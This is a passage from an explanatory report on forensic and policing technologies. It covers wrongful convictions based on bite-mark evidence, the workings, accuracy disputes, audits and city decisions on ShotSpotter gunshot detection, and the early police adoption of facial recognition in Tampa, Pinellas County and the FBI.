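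The argument for exclusion matters most, because excluding a suspect can protect an innocent person. But a dentist who doesn't know how far skin can distort a bite mark may exclude the person who made the bite. *Exploring the degrees of distortion in simulated human bite marks* found that skin and changes of posture altered the angles of the tooth marks, and concluded that even exclusions might be invalid. Lawyers who hire dentists to challenge an old match also ask for much less than prosecutors once did, since they need to show only that the match had no basis.

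Some of the mistakes came after 2000. Sheila Denton spent 15 years in prison in Georgia for a murder committed in 2004. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the dentist in her case later said he would not make the bite-mark comparison today, because the cause of the injury was uncertain. The judge in her case wrote that unreliable science should never be the basis of a conviction. The Innocence Project listed her as exonerated in September 2026.

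### Convictions still in dispute in 2026

In August 2026 the Innocence Project's *What to Know About Charles McCrory* (2022, since updated) counted at least 42 wrongful convictions and indictments involving bite marks in the United States. The dentists had disputed an earlier total of 31, noting that the organisation's website listed only eight such cases among 204. The larger count probably includes people whom other lawyers represented.

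Two convictions were overturned in June 2026. The first was that of Robert Lyons in Oregon, who had spent 37 years in custody. He had been staying at the Eugene motel where Lori Stabenow was strangled in 1989, and she had six bite marks on her body. The forensic dentist the police normally used was unavailable, so they brought in one detective's own dentist, who had never examined bites on a body. Wilson (2026) reports in *A 1989 Eugene murder conviction relied on junk science* that this dentist pressed models of Lyons's teeth directly onto the marks, which may have altered them and left Lyons's saliva there. Lyons was the first person to benefit from an Oregon law that names bite-mark comparison as one of three discredited techniques. He left jail in July, but the original charges stand while prosecutors decide whether to try him again. They still have other evidence, including his wallet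 in her room and his DNA on one of her fingernails, though he says he had gone in and lifted her onto the bed.

In Louisiana, Jimmie Duncan spent 27 years on death row after being convicted of killing his girlfriend's 23-month-old daughter, whom he said he had found face down in the bath. The dentist was Michael West, who had also worked on the Brooks and Brewer cases. According to *He Was Convicted Based on Allegedly Fabricated Bite Mark Analysis* (Webster, 2025), West did not testify at Duncan's 1998 trial because the board had suspended him, and he has since said that he no longer thinks the method is reliable enough for court. A video that the jury never saw shows West grinding a mould of Duncan's teeth into the child's body, which he has described as a "direct comparison" technique.

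A judge overturned Duncan's conviction in April 2025. The district attorney, Steve Tew, appealed, arguing that bite marks were accepted science at the time of the trial and that some experts still find them useful. On 29 June 2026 the Louisiana Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Duncan. ProPublica reports that Tew also argued he did not need the bite marks, because Duncan had been alone with the child. But a defence expert concluded that she had drowned by accident, in which case there was no murder. According to *He Spent 27 Years on Death Row as a Wrongfully Convicted Man* (Webster and Flynn, 2026), Tew has until June 2027 to decide on a retrial.

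Charles McCrory is still in prison in Alabama for the 1985 murder of his wife. Richard Souviron, one of the dentists who testified against Ted Bundy, told the jury that McCrory's teeth matched marks on her body. Souviron has since withdrawn that testimony, and experts at a 2021 hearing said the marks were not bites. The state judge still denied McCrory relief, signing findings that the prosecutors had drafted. One finding was that any juror could have matched the teeth to the injuries without an expert. Kaus had reasoned similarly in *Marx*.

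The US Supreme Court declined to hear McCrory's case in July 2024, though Justice Sonia Sotomayor urged Congress and the states to pass laws for prisoners like him. On 21 September 2026 a federal judge, Austin Huffaker, overturned the conviction, calling bite-mark analysis "grossly unreliable". He gave Alabama six months to retry McCrory or release him. The state asked Huffaker to reconsider, and McCrory was still in prison on 28 October, according to *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife’s Murder* (Segura and Smith, 2026).

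Huffaker also wrote that no court would admit the alleged bite mark today. He is probably right about a claim as strong as Souviron's, which the board's guidelines now forbid. But these rulings concerned old convictions, and none bars bite marks from future trials. As of 2024 no American court had gone further than Oklahoma's partial ban. Trial judges seldom publish their decisions to admit evidence, so nobody has a reliable count of how often juries still hear bite-mark evidence.

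## Gunshot detection systems from the 1990s to 2026

Unlike bite-mark examiners, who rarely found out whether a match was right, police who answer a gunshot alert can usually find some evidence of whether it was right within minutes by looking for shell casings, a victim or a witness. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) began using microphones to locate gunfire in March 2015 and from the start recorded what its officers found at each alert. Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defenders' office, obtained the records through a freedom-of-information request and counted 75,266 alerts up to August 2024. Police had confirmed 16.57% of them. Over roughly the same years, the department expanded the system from 15 square miles to 90.

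### How the system works

New York uses ShotSpotter, the market leader, whose maker renamed itself SoundThinking in 2023. More than 180 cities use it, according to the company's *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions*. Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues (2021), all of whom worked for the company, explain the method in detail in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment*.

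The company puts microphones on rooftops and utility poles, usually 2 to 12 per square kilometre. A small computer in each sensor detects sudden loud sounds, records exactly when each one began, and sends that time to a central system. The sensors get the time from GPS satellites, so their clocks agree almost perfectly.

The location comes from differences in arrival time. Sound travels about 343 metres a second on a mild day. If sensor A picks up a bang one second before sensor B, the gun is 343 metres closer to A than to B. In general:

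Distance from gun to B − distance from gun to A = speed of sound × (arrival time at B − arrival time at A)

The points on a map that satisfy that equation form a curve called a hyperbola. A third sensor adds a second curve, and the gun is where the two cross. The curves can cross twice, so a fourth sensor may be needed to show which crossing is the right one.

Echoes are a bigger problem than clock errors. A bang that bounces off a building and travels an extra 100 metres arrives about 0.3 seconds late, which would put the gun in the wrong place. The software therefore looks for the largest set of arrival times that fit a single point and discards the others. This works only if more sensors pick up the shot than the minimum needed to calculate a location.

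The system then classifies the sound as gunfire or not. Software takes two seconds of audio from each of the two nearest sensors and turns it into a picture made of 19 tiles. Some tiles show the sound wave and its frequencies, and others show which sensors picked it up and where recent incidents nearby took place. An image-recognition program classifies the picture. The company trained this program on field recordings that its human reviewers had labelled. Calhoun and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of these recordings have no physical proof, such as casings or video, so some of the labels are probably wrong. The program has therefore learned largely to predict how a reviewer would label a sound. Its designers also combined the results from the two sensors in the way least likely to miss gunfire, which generally means more false positives.

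Finally, a reviewer at the company listens to the sound, looks at the data, and either alerts the police or dismisses the sound, ideally within 60 seconds of the shot. According to a summary of AP reporting, the company sent 291,726 alerts in 2021, and its reviewers agreed with the software more than 90% of the time.

In December 2018 Pittsburgh police tested ShotSpotter by firing 324 rounds from three types of handgun at nine places. The system detected every burst and located 96.9% of them within 25 metres. The day was cold with little wind, and Pittsburgh had unusually many sensors, but the results are still good evidence that the system can locate outdoor gunfire. The test didn't include fireworks or backfiring cars, so it didn't measure how often the system mistakes them for gunfire.

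SoundThinking's *Disclaimer* lists gunshots the system may miss, including those fired indoors or from guns of .25 calibre or smaller. It also advises users to corroborate the system's reports with shell casings and witness statements.

### From a federal field test to an annual subscription

Police in Redwood City, California, tried ShotSpotter in the mid-1990s, apparently the first official use of gunshot detection in an American city. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, paid criminologists to run the first independent tests of the technology, evaluating ShotSpotter in Redwood City and a rival system in Dallas. ShotSpotter detected about 80% of the test shots. The Dallas researchers warned that gunshot detection would probably add a good deal to police workloads. Neither trial could show whether the technology would reduce the number of people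 shot.

The company's sales terms make the system easy to buy. Cities pay an annual subscription of $65,000 to $90,000 per square mile, plus $10,000 per square mile to start, according to an article in Policing Insight by the criminologist Eric Piza. The equipment and data are available only on lease, according to the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority's *Police Technology*. A police force can start with a few square miles and extend the contract later, without making any single purchase large enough to attract the scrutiny that Congress gave the radiation monitors. New York began with five areas in Brooklyn and the Bronx and reached its 90 square miles through one new contract and a series of amendments.

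Federal grants help pay for gunshot detection systems. SoundThinking advertises a webinar on securing public safety grants in 2027 on the same page as its *ShotSpotter Community and Privacy Protections*. In May 2024, members of Congress wrote to the Department of Homeland Security questioning its funding of ShotSpotter. SoundThinking replied that the system was accurate and that its contracts guaranteed that accuracy.

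Demand for gunshot detection usually rises after a year with many shootings. Chicago tried ShotSpotter on about three square miles in 2012. In 2017, after a year with more than 750 murders, Mayor Rahm Emanuel's administration began expanding it, and by 2018 it covered about 136 square miles, more than half of the city. A mayor under pressure can have sensors working within months, but a controlled study takes years, and researchers did not publish one on whether the system reduced shootings in Chicago until 2024.

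### What the accuracy figure counts

SoundThinking claims that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate, with a false positive rate below 0.5%. To calculate these figures, the company decides which of the errors reported by its police customers were real, then compares that total with the number of incidents. Edgeworth Economics, a consultancy, audited the data at the company's request. The later edition of its audit, *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*, confirmed a rate of 97.69% for 2019 to 2021.

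An audit can confirm that the company counted the reported errors correctly, but not that customers reported every error. An officer who finds an empty street corner and no casings usually can't tell whether a gun or a firework made the noise, so he reports no error and the alert counts as correct. The computer scientists Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) concluded that the company's methods lacked a reasonable level of scientific rigour.

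New York's contract shows how such a score works. New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, which the city's elected financial watchdog published in June 2024, gives the formula:

Performance = alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noise)

In January 2022 the company sent 102 alerts in Manhattan, missed 18 confirmed shootings and wrongly dismissed 2. Its score was 102 ÷ 122, or 84%, below the 90% target. If it had also sent 100 alerts for fireworks, it would have passed with 202 ÷ 222, or 91%, because false alerts raise the score under this formula. If the company misses the target often enough, it owes the city a credit worth two weeks of fees, so it has a financial reason to send an alert when a reviewer is unsure.

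The contract therefore roughly measures how much gunfire the system catches, but not its positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are real gunfire. The share of alerts that are confirmed underestimates that value.

The origin of the 90% figure has been disputed. In 2017 Paul Greene, a ShotSpotter employee, told a San Francisco court that the guarantee "was put together by our sales and marketing department, not our engineers", according to ABA Journal's *Public defenders say modified ShotSpotter coordinates were used to implicate client*. ShotSpotter (2021) said that a news report had twisted his words and that the 97% figure came directly from police reports. Both accounts may be true, since 90% is the accuracy the company guarantees and 97% is the rate it calculates from reported mistakes.

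The company also said that courts had admitted its evidence in more than 190 cases in 20 states, and that the evidence had survived ten *Frye* challenges and one under *Daubert*. But court cases are a poor guide to the reliability of ordinary alerts, because prosecutors tend to use ShotSpotter when they already know a shooting happened and need its time and place. Calculating the location is also the best-tested part of the system.

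### Two audits

In August 2021 Chicago's Inspector General, a city watchdog, was the first authoritative body to issue a major adverse finding on the technology. The Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor's *Overview of Municipal Evaluations on Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024) reports that between January 2020 and May 2021, Chicago police responded to 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts and found evidence of a gun crime at 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Officers recorded an outcome for only 41,830 alerts, and among those the share was 10.9%.

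The Inspector General also found that the alerts had changed how officers treated people. Officers documented at least one investigatory stop in direct response to 1,056 of the alerts. A keyword search found another 1,366 stops that might be connected, and in many of the sampled reports the officer mentioned how often alerts came from the area rather than a particular alert. Unconfirmed alerts could therefore make a neighbourhood look more dangerous, and officers could stop residents partly for that reason.

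The New York auditors looked at eight months in 2022 and 2023, and found that police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts. For June 2023 they also worked out how long officers spent on the rest, by matching two sets of police records:

| What police found | Alerts | Average time at the scene | Total time, one officer per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 (13%) | not counted | not counted |
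| Unconfirmed: no evidence either way | 771 (82%) | 32 minutes | 411.2 hours |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 (5%) | 20 minutes | 15.7 hours |
| All alerts not confirmed | 818 (87%) | | 426.9 hours |

That is about 36 twelve-hour shifts, or twice as many if two officers went each time. It comes to about 14 hours a day across 90 square miles, less than one officer on duty around the clock. The subscription probably costs more than the officers' time. New York was paying $22 million for three years, about $7.3 million a year. If every month resembled June 2023, the city would get roughly 1,460 confirmed alerts a year, at about $5,000 each.

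Police would have learned of most of those shootings anyway, since people also called 911 about 89 of the 122 confirmed in June. Police might otherwise have missed the other 33. At that rate, the system alerts them to about 400 such shootings a year, at around $18,000 each. Whether this is good value depends on what police do with the information. In nine years of records analysed by Brooklyn Defender Services, fewer than 0.9% of alerts led police to a gun and 0.7% led to an arrest.

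The 47 unfounded alerts made up 5% of the month's total. Even if every unconfirmed alert was a real shot, that is ten times the false positive rate SoundThinking advertises.

### Does "unconfirmed" mean "false"?

SoundThinking (2024) objected that the New York audit "measures the wrong thing". In its reply to the Chicago report, the company argued that an alert is itself evidence of gunfire, because it comes with a recording, a time and a location. It said officers may find nothing because they arrived late or searched briefly, because the gunman picked up his casings, or because witnesses had left. The NYPD similarly said that detectives sometimes confirm a shooting days later and that its records do not show these later confirmations.

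The records don't show how many of the 771 unconfirmed alerts in June 2023 were real gunshots. The share of that month's alerts that were correct could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the 771 were real, to 95%, if all of them were.

A pilot in Durham, North Carolina, helps to narrow the range because police there answered both alerts and 911 calls in the same streets. The city ran ShotSpotter for a year from late 2022, and Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice evaluated it. The Minneapolis auditors reproduce the main results, and the confirmation rates below follow from them:

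| How police learned of the gunfire | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter only | about 825 | about 73 | 9% |
| 911 call only | about 405 | about 113 | 28% |
| Both | about 217 | about 96 | 44% |

Police confirmed 911 calls three times as often as alerts that nobody phoned in, even though missing casings and witnesses who have left should make both hard to confirm. Many of those alerts may not have been gunfire. Others may have been a few shots fired into the air on a vacant lot, which leave less evidence than a shooting that prompts a 911 call. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but the Durham figures cannot show how much each contributes.

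In New York, alerts rose by 200% to 250% around 4 July, and police confirmed a smaller share of them. Fireworks are the most obvious explanation, though some people also fire guns to celebrate. Before signing a contract, a city could ask for a live-fire trial that includes fireworks and backfiring engines, which would resolve more of the dispute than either side's arguments have.

### Are most shootings never phoned in?

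SoundThinking often says that 80% or more of gunfire goes unreported. Its *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites research from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, that found only 12% of gunfire incidents lead to a 911 call. The researchers got that figure by comparing 911 calls with ShotSpotter alerts. The figure is valid only if the alerts are correct, so it cannot be used to show that they are.

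The figure is much lower for confirmed shootings. In New York, 27% of confirmed alerts had no matching 911 call. This is probably an underestimate, because a 911 call is one way the NYPD confirms an alert, so shootings that nobody reported are less likely to be in the sample. In Durham, where the count also includes shootings that ShotSpotter missed, police learned of 26% of confirmed gunfire only through the sensors and another 40% only through 911 calls.

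The company's claim is strongest for gunfire that hits nobody. In Durham, alerts for gunfire that nobody phoned in led police to collect casings or other evidence in 71 additional incidents, nearly doubling the total, and to make arrests in seven more. This is a benefit because casings can link a gun to other crimes, but the city had to send officers out 2.3 more times a day to get it.

### Do police reach victims sooner?

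Most studies find that officers reach a ShotSpotter alert somewhat faster than a 911 call. The company lists response times of 3.7 minutes for alerts and 5.4 for 911 calls in Camden, New Jersey, and 1.5 and 2.6 minutes in Winston-Salem, North Carolina. In Durham, the median response time to 911 calls fell by 1.2 minutes in the pilot area compared with the rest of the city. A newer study of Detroit, summarised by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026), found no meaningful effect on response times.

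In New York, officers took 3 minutes 50 seconds to reach the scene of a ShotSpotter alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds to reach the scene of a 911 call about shots outdoors, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds. Publicly available data had suggested a five-minute difference, but that figure came from comparing alerts with all critical 911 calls, which include burglaries. The NYPD replied that witnesses may hesitate before calling, and the auditors agreed that nobody could measure the delay. If callers wait a minute, the difference measured from the gunshot is about two minutes, because ShotSpotter takes 43 seconds to send an alert.

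Two minutes can matter to someone who is bleeding, but only if the system detects the shooting. In Durham's pilot area, someone was wounded or killed in 52 incidents. ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26 of them, and people called 911 for 50. The system is not meant to detect indoor shootings, but the evaluators attributed eight of the 26 misses to human or system error. Excluding the other 18 misses, it detected 26 of 34 shootings, or about 76%. In one case officers arrived in time to give first aid and may have saved a life.

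Someone reported the shooting by telephone for at least 50 of the 52 victims. That is hard to reconcile with SoundThinking's best-known example. In a reply to critics, the company used a figure from a police report to claim that ShotSpotter had directed Oakland police to 386 victims for whom there was no 911 call. Oakland residents may be less willing or slower to call, which could explain the difference.

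The system can also delay help for people who call 911, because an officer searching for casings at one corner is not free to answer a call about a robbery at another. Chicago's police districts got ShotSpotter at different times, which let the economists Toshio Ferrazares and Michael Topper compare how police answered the most urgent 911 calls before and after. They found that once a district had the system, dispatchers sent officers to those calls about a minute later, and officers arrived nearly two minutes later and were less likely to make an arrest. SoundThinking denies that the system slows 911 responses in its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024).

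### Do fewer people get shot?

Researchers have found little sign that gunshot detection reduces gun violence. Mitchell Doucette and colleagues compared 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016, some with ShotSpotter and some without, and found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. This is weak evidence on its own, because a system covering a few square miles could have a local effect without changing the county total.

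Piza and his colleagues avoided that problem by using more than 15 years of data from the covered areas of Chicago and Kansas City. In Chicago, they compared each police district that got the system with a weighted mix of districts that had followed the same trends but did not yet have it. Police recovered more guns in the covered districts, but the system had no effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings or gun crime overall. Shootings, gun assaults and armed robberies did not change in Kansas City either. Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn't reduce crime* quotes Piza as saying that the system detects gunshots faster and gets officers to the scene sooner.

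In St. Louis, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Studies Exploring Acoustic Gunshot Detection Systems' Efficacy to Reduce Gun Violence*, Mares and Blackburn found that gun crime rose and fell apparently at random in neighbourhoods with and without the system. In their 2021 study of a larger area of the city, residents were making about 30% fewer calls about gunfire, but violent crime had not fallen. There might have been less shooting, or residents might have stopped calling because they expected the sensors to report it. The company sensibly tells people to keep calling, since the system covers only part of most cities. In Detroit, 911 calls fell after the system was introduced and later rose again.

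The strongest test was in Philadelphia, where researchers randomly chose which locations would get a rival system that paired sensors with street cameras. Police received 259% more reports of gunfire from those locations, but the number they could confirm did not rise significantly.

However, Dennis Mares, one of the St. Louis researchers, later reported that gun assaults in covered parts of Cincinnati fell by 46% compared with similar areas, and a study of Winston-Salem found a 24% fall in violent gun crime. Police in these cities may have used the alerts better than other forces did. Several larger studies found no reduction, so a city can't assume it will get the same result.

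SoundThinking now calls reducing gun violence the "wrong expectation" for ShotSpotter, but its website describes the system as a critical part of strategies for preventing and reducing gun violence. According to Northeastern University's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter*, the original sales pitch promised more arrests and convictions, and therefore less gun violence.

### Why cities with similar evidence decided differently

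| City | Local evidence | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland, Oregon | Privacy review and survey of residents, no trial | Mayor | Dropped the planned pilot, June 2023 |
| Durham | One-year pilot with an independent evaluation | City council | Ended it, March 2024 |
| Chicago | 9% of alerts led to evidence of a gun crime | Mayor | Shut it down, September 2024 |
| New York | 8% to 20% of alerts confirmed | Police department | Renewed for three years, February 2025 |
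| Detroit | Study finding no meaningful effect on response times | City council, 5 to 4 | Extended for nine months, June 2026 |
| Phoenix (rival system) | Police evaluation finding faster responses | City council, 8 to 1 | Renewed for five years, December 2026 |

Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract and New York kept its own, although the evidence in the two cities was almost the same. Chicago's mayor could end the contract himself, and Brandon Johnson had promised to do so in his 2023 campaign. Activists in Chicago had also organised against the system after a police officer answering a ShotSpotter alert shot and killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo in 2021.

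New York's Comptroller could only advise the police on whether ShotSpotter was worth having. The auditors recommended that the NYPD properly evaluate the system before renewing the contract in December 2024. The department, which had been recording the results of alerts for nine years, answered that an evaluation was not feasible in the almost six months left and that losing the system might endanger the public.

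The Comptroller has one binding power, because city contracts must be registered with that office. On 5 February 2025 Comptroller Brad Lander refused to register the renewal of the ShotSpotter contract. According to New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), the audit played no part, because the office may reject a contract only for procedural faults. He refused because the renewal included an option for a fourth year, which the city's purchasing rules did not allow. SoundThinking responded that the NYPD had asked for the option. Thirteen days after the refusal, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million and reported that the system's accuracy in New York averaged 94% in 2024.

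It also matters whether a city already has a permanent system. Portland and Durham risked little by saying no. Durham's pilot had an end date, so continuing it required a vote, and by then the council had an independent evaluation. New Orleans likewise dropped a pilot in 2026. Where the system is permanent, officials who cancel it may be blamed for the next victim nobody finds in time, much as an intelligence official who abolished the polygraph would be blamed for the next spy.

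Chicago's experience since 2024 illustrates the political risk. By June 2026 the search for a ShotSpotter replacement had stalled in the city's procurement department (ABC7 Chicago, *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department*, 2026), and the mayor's allies on the council were asking whether the city needed one at all. In November a little over 72% of voters backed bringing gunshot detection back in a nonbinding referendum (Hecke, *Gunshot detection wins overwhelming support in Chicago*, 2026). Two weeks later the council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026). CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology* reported that Mayor Johnson was preparing to test a possible replacement.

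Gunshot detection usually costs too little to force a debate. Phoenix will spend up to $6.1 million over five years, from a police budget of $1.1 billion a year. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) reports a police evaluation that found response times in the covered areas had fallen from 18 minutes to 12. A 2021 Arizona State University study offered only "preliminary support" and called for a more rigorous study. A police commander said crime had also fallen, but conceded that there were too many variables to credit the sensors.

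Savannah, Georgia, renewed ShotSpotter in February 2026 for four square miles at $274,458 a year. Savannah City Council's *Authorize the City Manager to Execute a Contract* (2026) lists advantages that include a fixed price for three years and more predictable budgets. These are sensible reasons for a city that already wants the system to prefer a long contract to a short one.

Detroit's vote was closer. At a March budget briefing, Police Chief Todd Bettison credited ShotSpotter with 256 arrests in 2025, but at a council meeting in May he credited it with 78, according to BridgeDetroit (2026). He wanted the extension to allow time for bids from other suppliers. *Detroit may replace its controversial ShotSpotter technology* (2026) reports that he told the council ShotSpotter had been the only technology available when the city started. WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter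 gunshot detection contract* (2026) puts the cost of the extension at $2.1 million. Competition may lower the price, but a city that compares suppliers using their own accuracy figures will learn little about which is most accurate.

A few cities now pay for independent evaluations. Fayetteville, North Carolina, hired the Durham evaluators to study its system, which covers about 3% of the city. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice published the results in *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (2025).

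### Surveillance ordinances

The earliest binding restrictions on gunshot detection appear to be local surveillance ordinances, such as Oakland's of 2018 and San Francisco's of 2019. San Francisco's ordinance covers systems already in use as well as new purchases. A city department must publish a report on the technology's likely impact and a policy for its use, and the elected Board of Supervisors must approve the policy. The department then reports every year. New York's law, passed in 2020, is weaker. It requires the NYPD to publish a policy for each surveillance technology and take public comments, but it does not require the city council's approval. The NYPD last updated its policy, *ShotSpotter* (2026), in February 2026, changing matters such as data security and retention.

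These ordinances mainly address privacy, and ShotSpotter's privacy risks are fairly mild. New York University's Policing Project, which reviewed the system at the company's request, thought the risk of anyone using it to listen to conversations was low. The larger risk is that inaccurate alerts will send police rushing to places where nobody has fired a gun. An ordinance can reveal how accurate the system is only if someone independent supplies the data.

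In its impact report, the City of San Francisco (2021) states that the sensors "reliably detect and accurately triangulate" gunshots and that "sophisticated machine algorithms" filter the results. These phrases appear almost word for word in SoundThinking's answers to frequently asked questions.

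## How police forces took up facial recognition, 2001 to 2019

Police departments often got access to facial recognition without buying it. By 2016 at least a quarter of American state and local departments had the option to search a database of faces, many of them through another agency's system. Surveillance ordinances are harder to apply in such cases, because there is no purchase to give the public a chance to object.

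### How a face search works

Facial recognition software estimates how alike two pictures of faces are. Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle (2016), in *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a study from Georgetown University's law school, describe the steps:

1. The software finds the face in a picture, then scales and rotates it so that every face is in the same position.
2. It turns the face into a template, a set of numbers describing features such as eye position and skin texture. During training on pairs of photos of the same person, it has learned which features are most reliable.
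3. It compares this template with the template of each photo in a database and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It returns either every photo that scores above a chosen threshold or a fixed number of the highest scorers in ranked order. Police call these photos candidates.

A high score means only that two faces look alike to the software.

In retrospective facial recognition, an officer searches with a stored image, such as a CCTV still, and has time to study the possible matches. Live facial recognition compares passers-by on camera with a watchlist, and officers have to act on an alert before the person walks away.

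Searching a larger database returns more false matches. Suppose police search for a robber using a still from a security camera, and the threshold is so strict that photos of two different people pass it only once in a million comparisons. A search of 30 million photos, roughly what the FBI held in 2015, would return about 30 photos of the wrong people. If the robber is in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about 31 candidates, so the positive predictive value is about 3%. If he isn't in the database, every candidate is innocent of the robbery. A stricter threshold would remove most of the false matches, but it would also miss more robbers, especially when the still is blurred or taken from above.

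### Tampa, 2001 to 2003

The first police street cameras with facial recognition were in Newham, a borough of east London, in 1998. Gates (2010), in *The Tampa "Smart CCTV" Experiment*, quotes the borough's security chief, who wanted to reduce the public's fear of crime and make criminals think they were more likely to be caught. The software could do both without working, as long as people believed in it, just as the polygraph relied on suspects' belief.

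Facial recognition was independently tested before police adopted it, which is unusual for police technology. US government evaluations in 1996 found that accuracy dropped sharply when the software searched for one face among many using pictures of varying quality. A second round in 2000 found that commercial products still performed poorly on faces from video.

In January 2001 police in Tampa, Florida, used a borrowed facial recognition system at the Super Bowl, the American football championship. They feared a terrorist attack, according to *Super Bowl Surveillance* (Woodward, 2001), a paper for the research organisation RAND. Police secretly scanned 72,000 spectators, according to Time's *Welcome to the Snooper Bowl*, and said the system picked out 19 people with outstanding warrants. The Los Angeles Times (2001) noted that none was a serious criminal and that there were no arrests that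 might have confirmed who the 19 were.

That June the Tampa police connected software from Visionics to 36 cameras in Ybor City, a nightlife district. The company supplied it free. A former police chief told Vice's *That Time the Super Bowl Secretly Used Facial Recognition Software on Fans* that the city wanted to find out whether the software had any benefit. Gates found signs that several council members had not fully understood what they had approved.

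Tampa's Ybor City district could draw 30,000 people on a weekend night, and the facial recognition database held more than 24,000 mugshots. Scanning everyone would have meant 720 million comparisons, so an error rate of one in a million would have produced 720 false alerts. In a 2002 trial at Boston's airport, two systems recognised volunteers posing as terrorists 153 times and missed them 96 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *One Last City Is Scanning for Faces in the Crowd*. If 30 people in the Ybor City crowd had been wanted, cameras with that detection rate would have caught about 18 of them, and at least 97% of the alerts would have been wrong.

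Tampa police logs obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) showed that the city's facial recognition software produced many false matches and no correct ones. The ACLU's *Poor Performance of Tampa's Face-Recognition Technology* also reports that the police had not actively used the software since August 2001, two months after it was installed.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 kept Tampa's facial recognition project alive. A congressman who opposed the cameras had asked for hearings on police surveillance, but when Congress held them in October, members discussed how fast to install facial recognition at airports and borders. In May 2002 the Tampa police were still recommending the system to the city council, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Ybor City Surveillance Cameras Yielding No Arrests* (2002). They dropped it in August 2003, after two years without an arrest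 or a correct identification. A spokesman said they did so because of the lack of arrests, not the privacy complaints. The system was probably easier to drop because the department had paid nothing for it and had no budget decision to defend.

### Pinellas County's jail

The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, across the bay from Tampa, started at about the same time and still had its system two decades later. In 2000 a local congressman obtained a $3.5 million federal grant for it, according to Florida Trend's *Florida law enforcement's new tools of the trade*. The grant was meant to demonstrate facial recognition for Florida's police, so the technology had been chosen before the office received the money.

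The project's director, James Main, chose to start in the county jail. American City & County's *Facial Recognition in Action*, an enthusiastic account, describes how deputies photographed each new prisoner and compared the picture with more than 700,000 earlier ones. The software could expose a prisoner who gave a false name, and deputies used it again before release to check that they were letting out the right person. From 2004, deputies could also photograph drivers who had no identification and search the database from the patrol car.

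The base rate explains much of the difference between the two projects. More than 60% of the people arrested in Pinellas were repeat offenders, so the jail's database probably contained the person in front of the camera. Hardly anyone walking through Ybor City was on the watchlist. Prisoners also face the camera in good light, and fingerprints can confirm or rule out a doubtful match.

TechBeat's *Florida Facial Recognition System Unmasks Identity, Boosts Arrests* (2010) credits the system with 496 arrests by 2009. Florida Trend reports about 1,000 successes up to 2013 and another 400 since 2014, when agencies were making roughly 4,600 searches a month. At that rate, about 55,000 a year, well under 1% of searches led to a recorded success. Many others may have helped without anyone recording it, but none of these figures shows how many searches pointed to the wrong person.

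### Access without a purchase

A working system attracted other agencies, which could use it without buying their own. By 2016, 242 agencies had access to the Pinellas system, which also searched 22 million Florida driving licence and identity card photos. Officers did not need reasonable suspicion to run a search. When Georgetown researchers asked the sheriff whether his office audited searches for misuse, he said, "No, not really," according to *The Perpetual Line-Up*. Ohio's system was open to hundreds of agencies and remained almost unknown to the public for five years.

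The FBI's system grew out of a collection of mugshots that police forces had sent in with fingerprints. The FBI began letting some states search these photos by face in December 2011, and seven states had access by the end of 2015. A separate FBI unit could search, or ask others to search, visa photos and the databases of 16 states, including driving licences. Altogether, the unit had access to 411 million photos. The law required a published privacy assessment first, but the Justice Department did not approve one for the unit until more than three years after it started work.

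In May 2016 GAO published what appears to be the first major adverse finding by an official body on police use of the technology. GAO's *Face Recognition Technology* (2016) reports that the FBI had required its system to find the right person, if he was in the database, at least 85% of the time. In testing it did so 86% of the time. But the auditors found several gaps:

- The test counted a success if the right photo appeared anywhere in a list of 50. Users could ask for as few as two photos, and the FBI had not tested shorter lists.
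- The test database held 926,000 photos, and the real one about 30 million. Accuracy tends to fall as a database grows, because it contains more look-alikes.
- The FBI had set a limit of 20% on false positives, then decided that it did not matter and never tested it.
- It had not checked the accuracy of the state systems it used.

FBI officials argued that a candidate list was only a source of leads, so false positives were not relevant. This was partly defensible, because trained specialists reviewed the results for FBI agents and passed on one or two photos at most. But states searching the FBI's database automatically received the whole list and had to review it themselves. In Nextgov's *GAO wants more privacy protections for facial recognition data* (2016), a GAO lawyer said FBI officials thought of the technology as "the same as looking through mug shots". That may explain why they saw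 little need to test it.

GAO could only recommend changes. The Justice Department disagreed with three of the six recommendations, and by May 2019 the FBI had fully carried out one, according to GAO's follow-up, *Face Recognition Technology* (2019).

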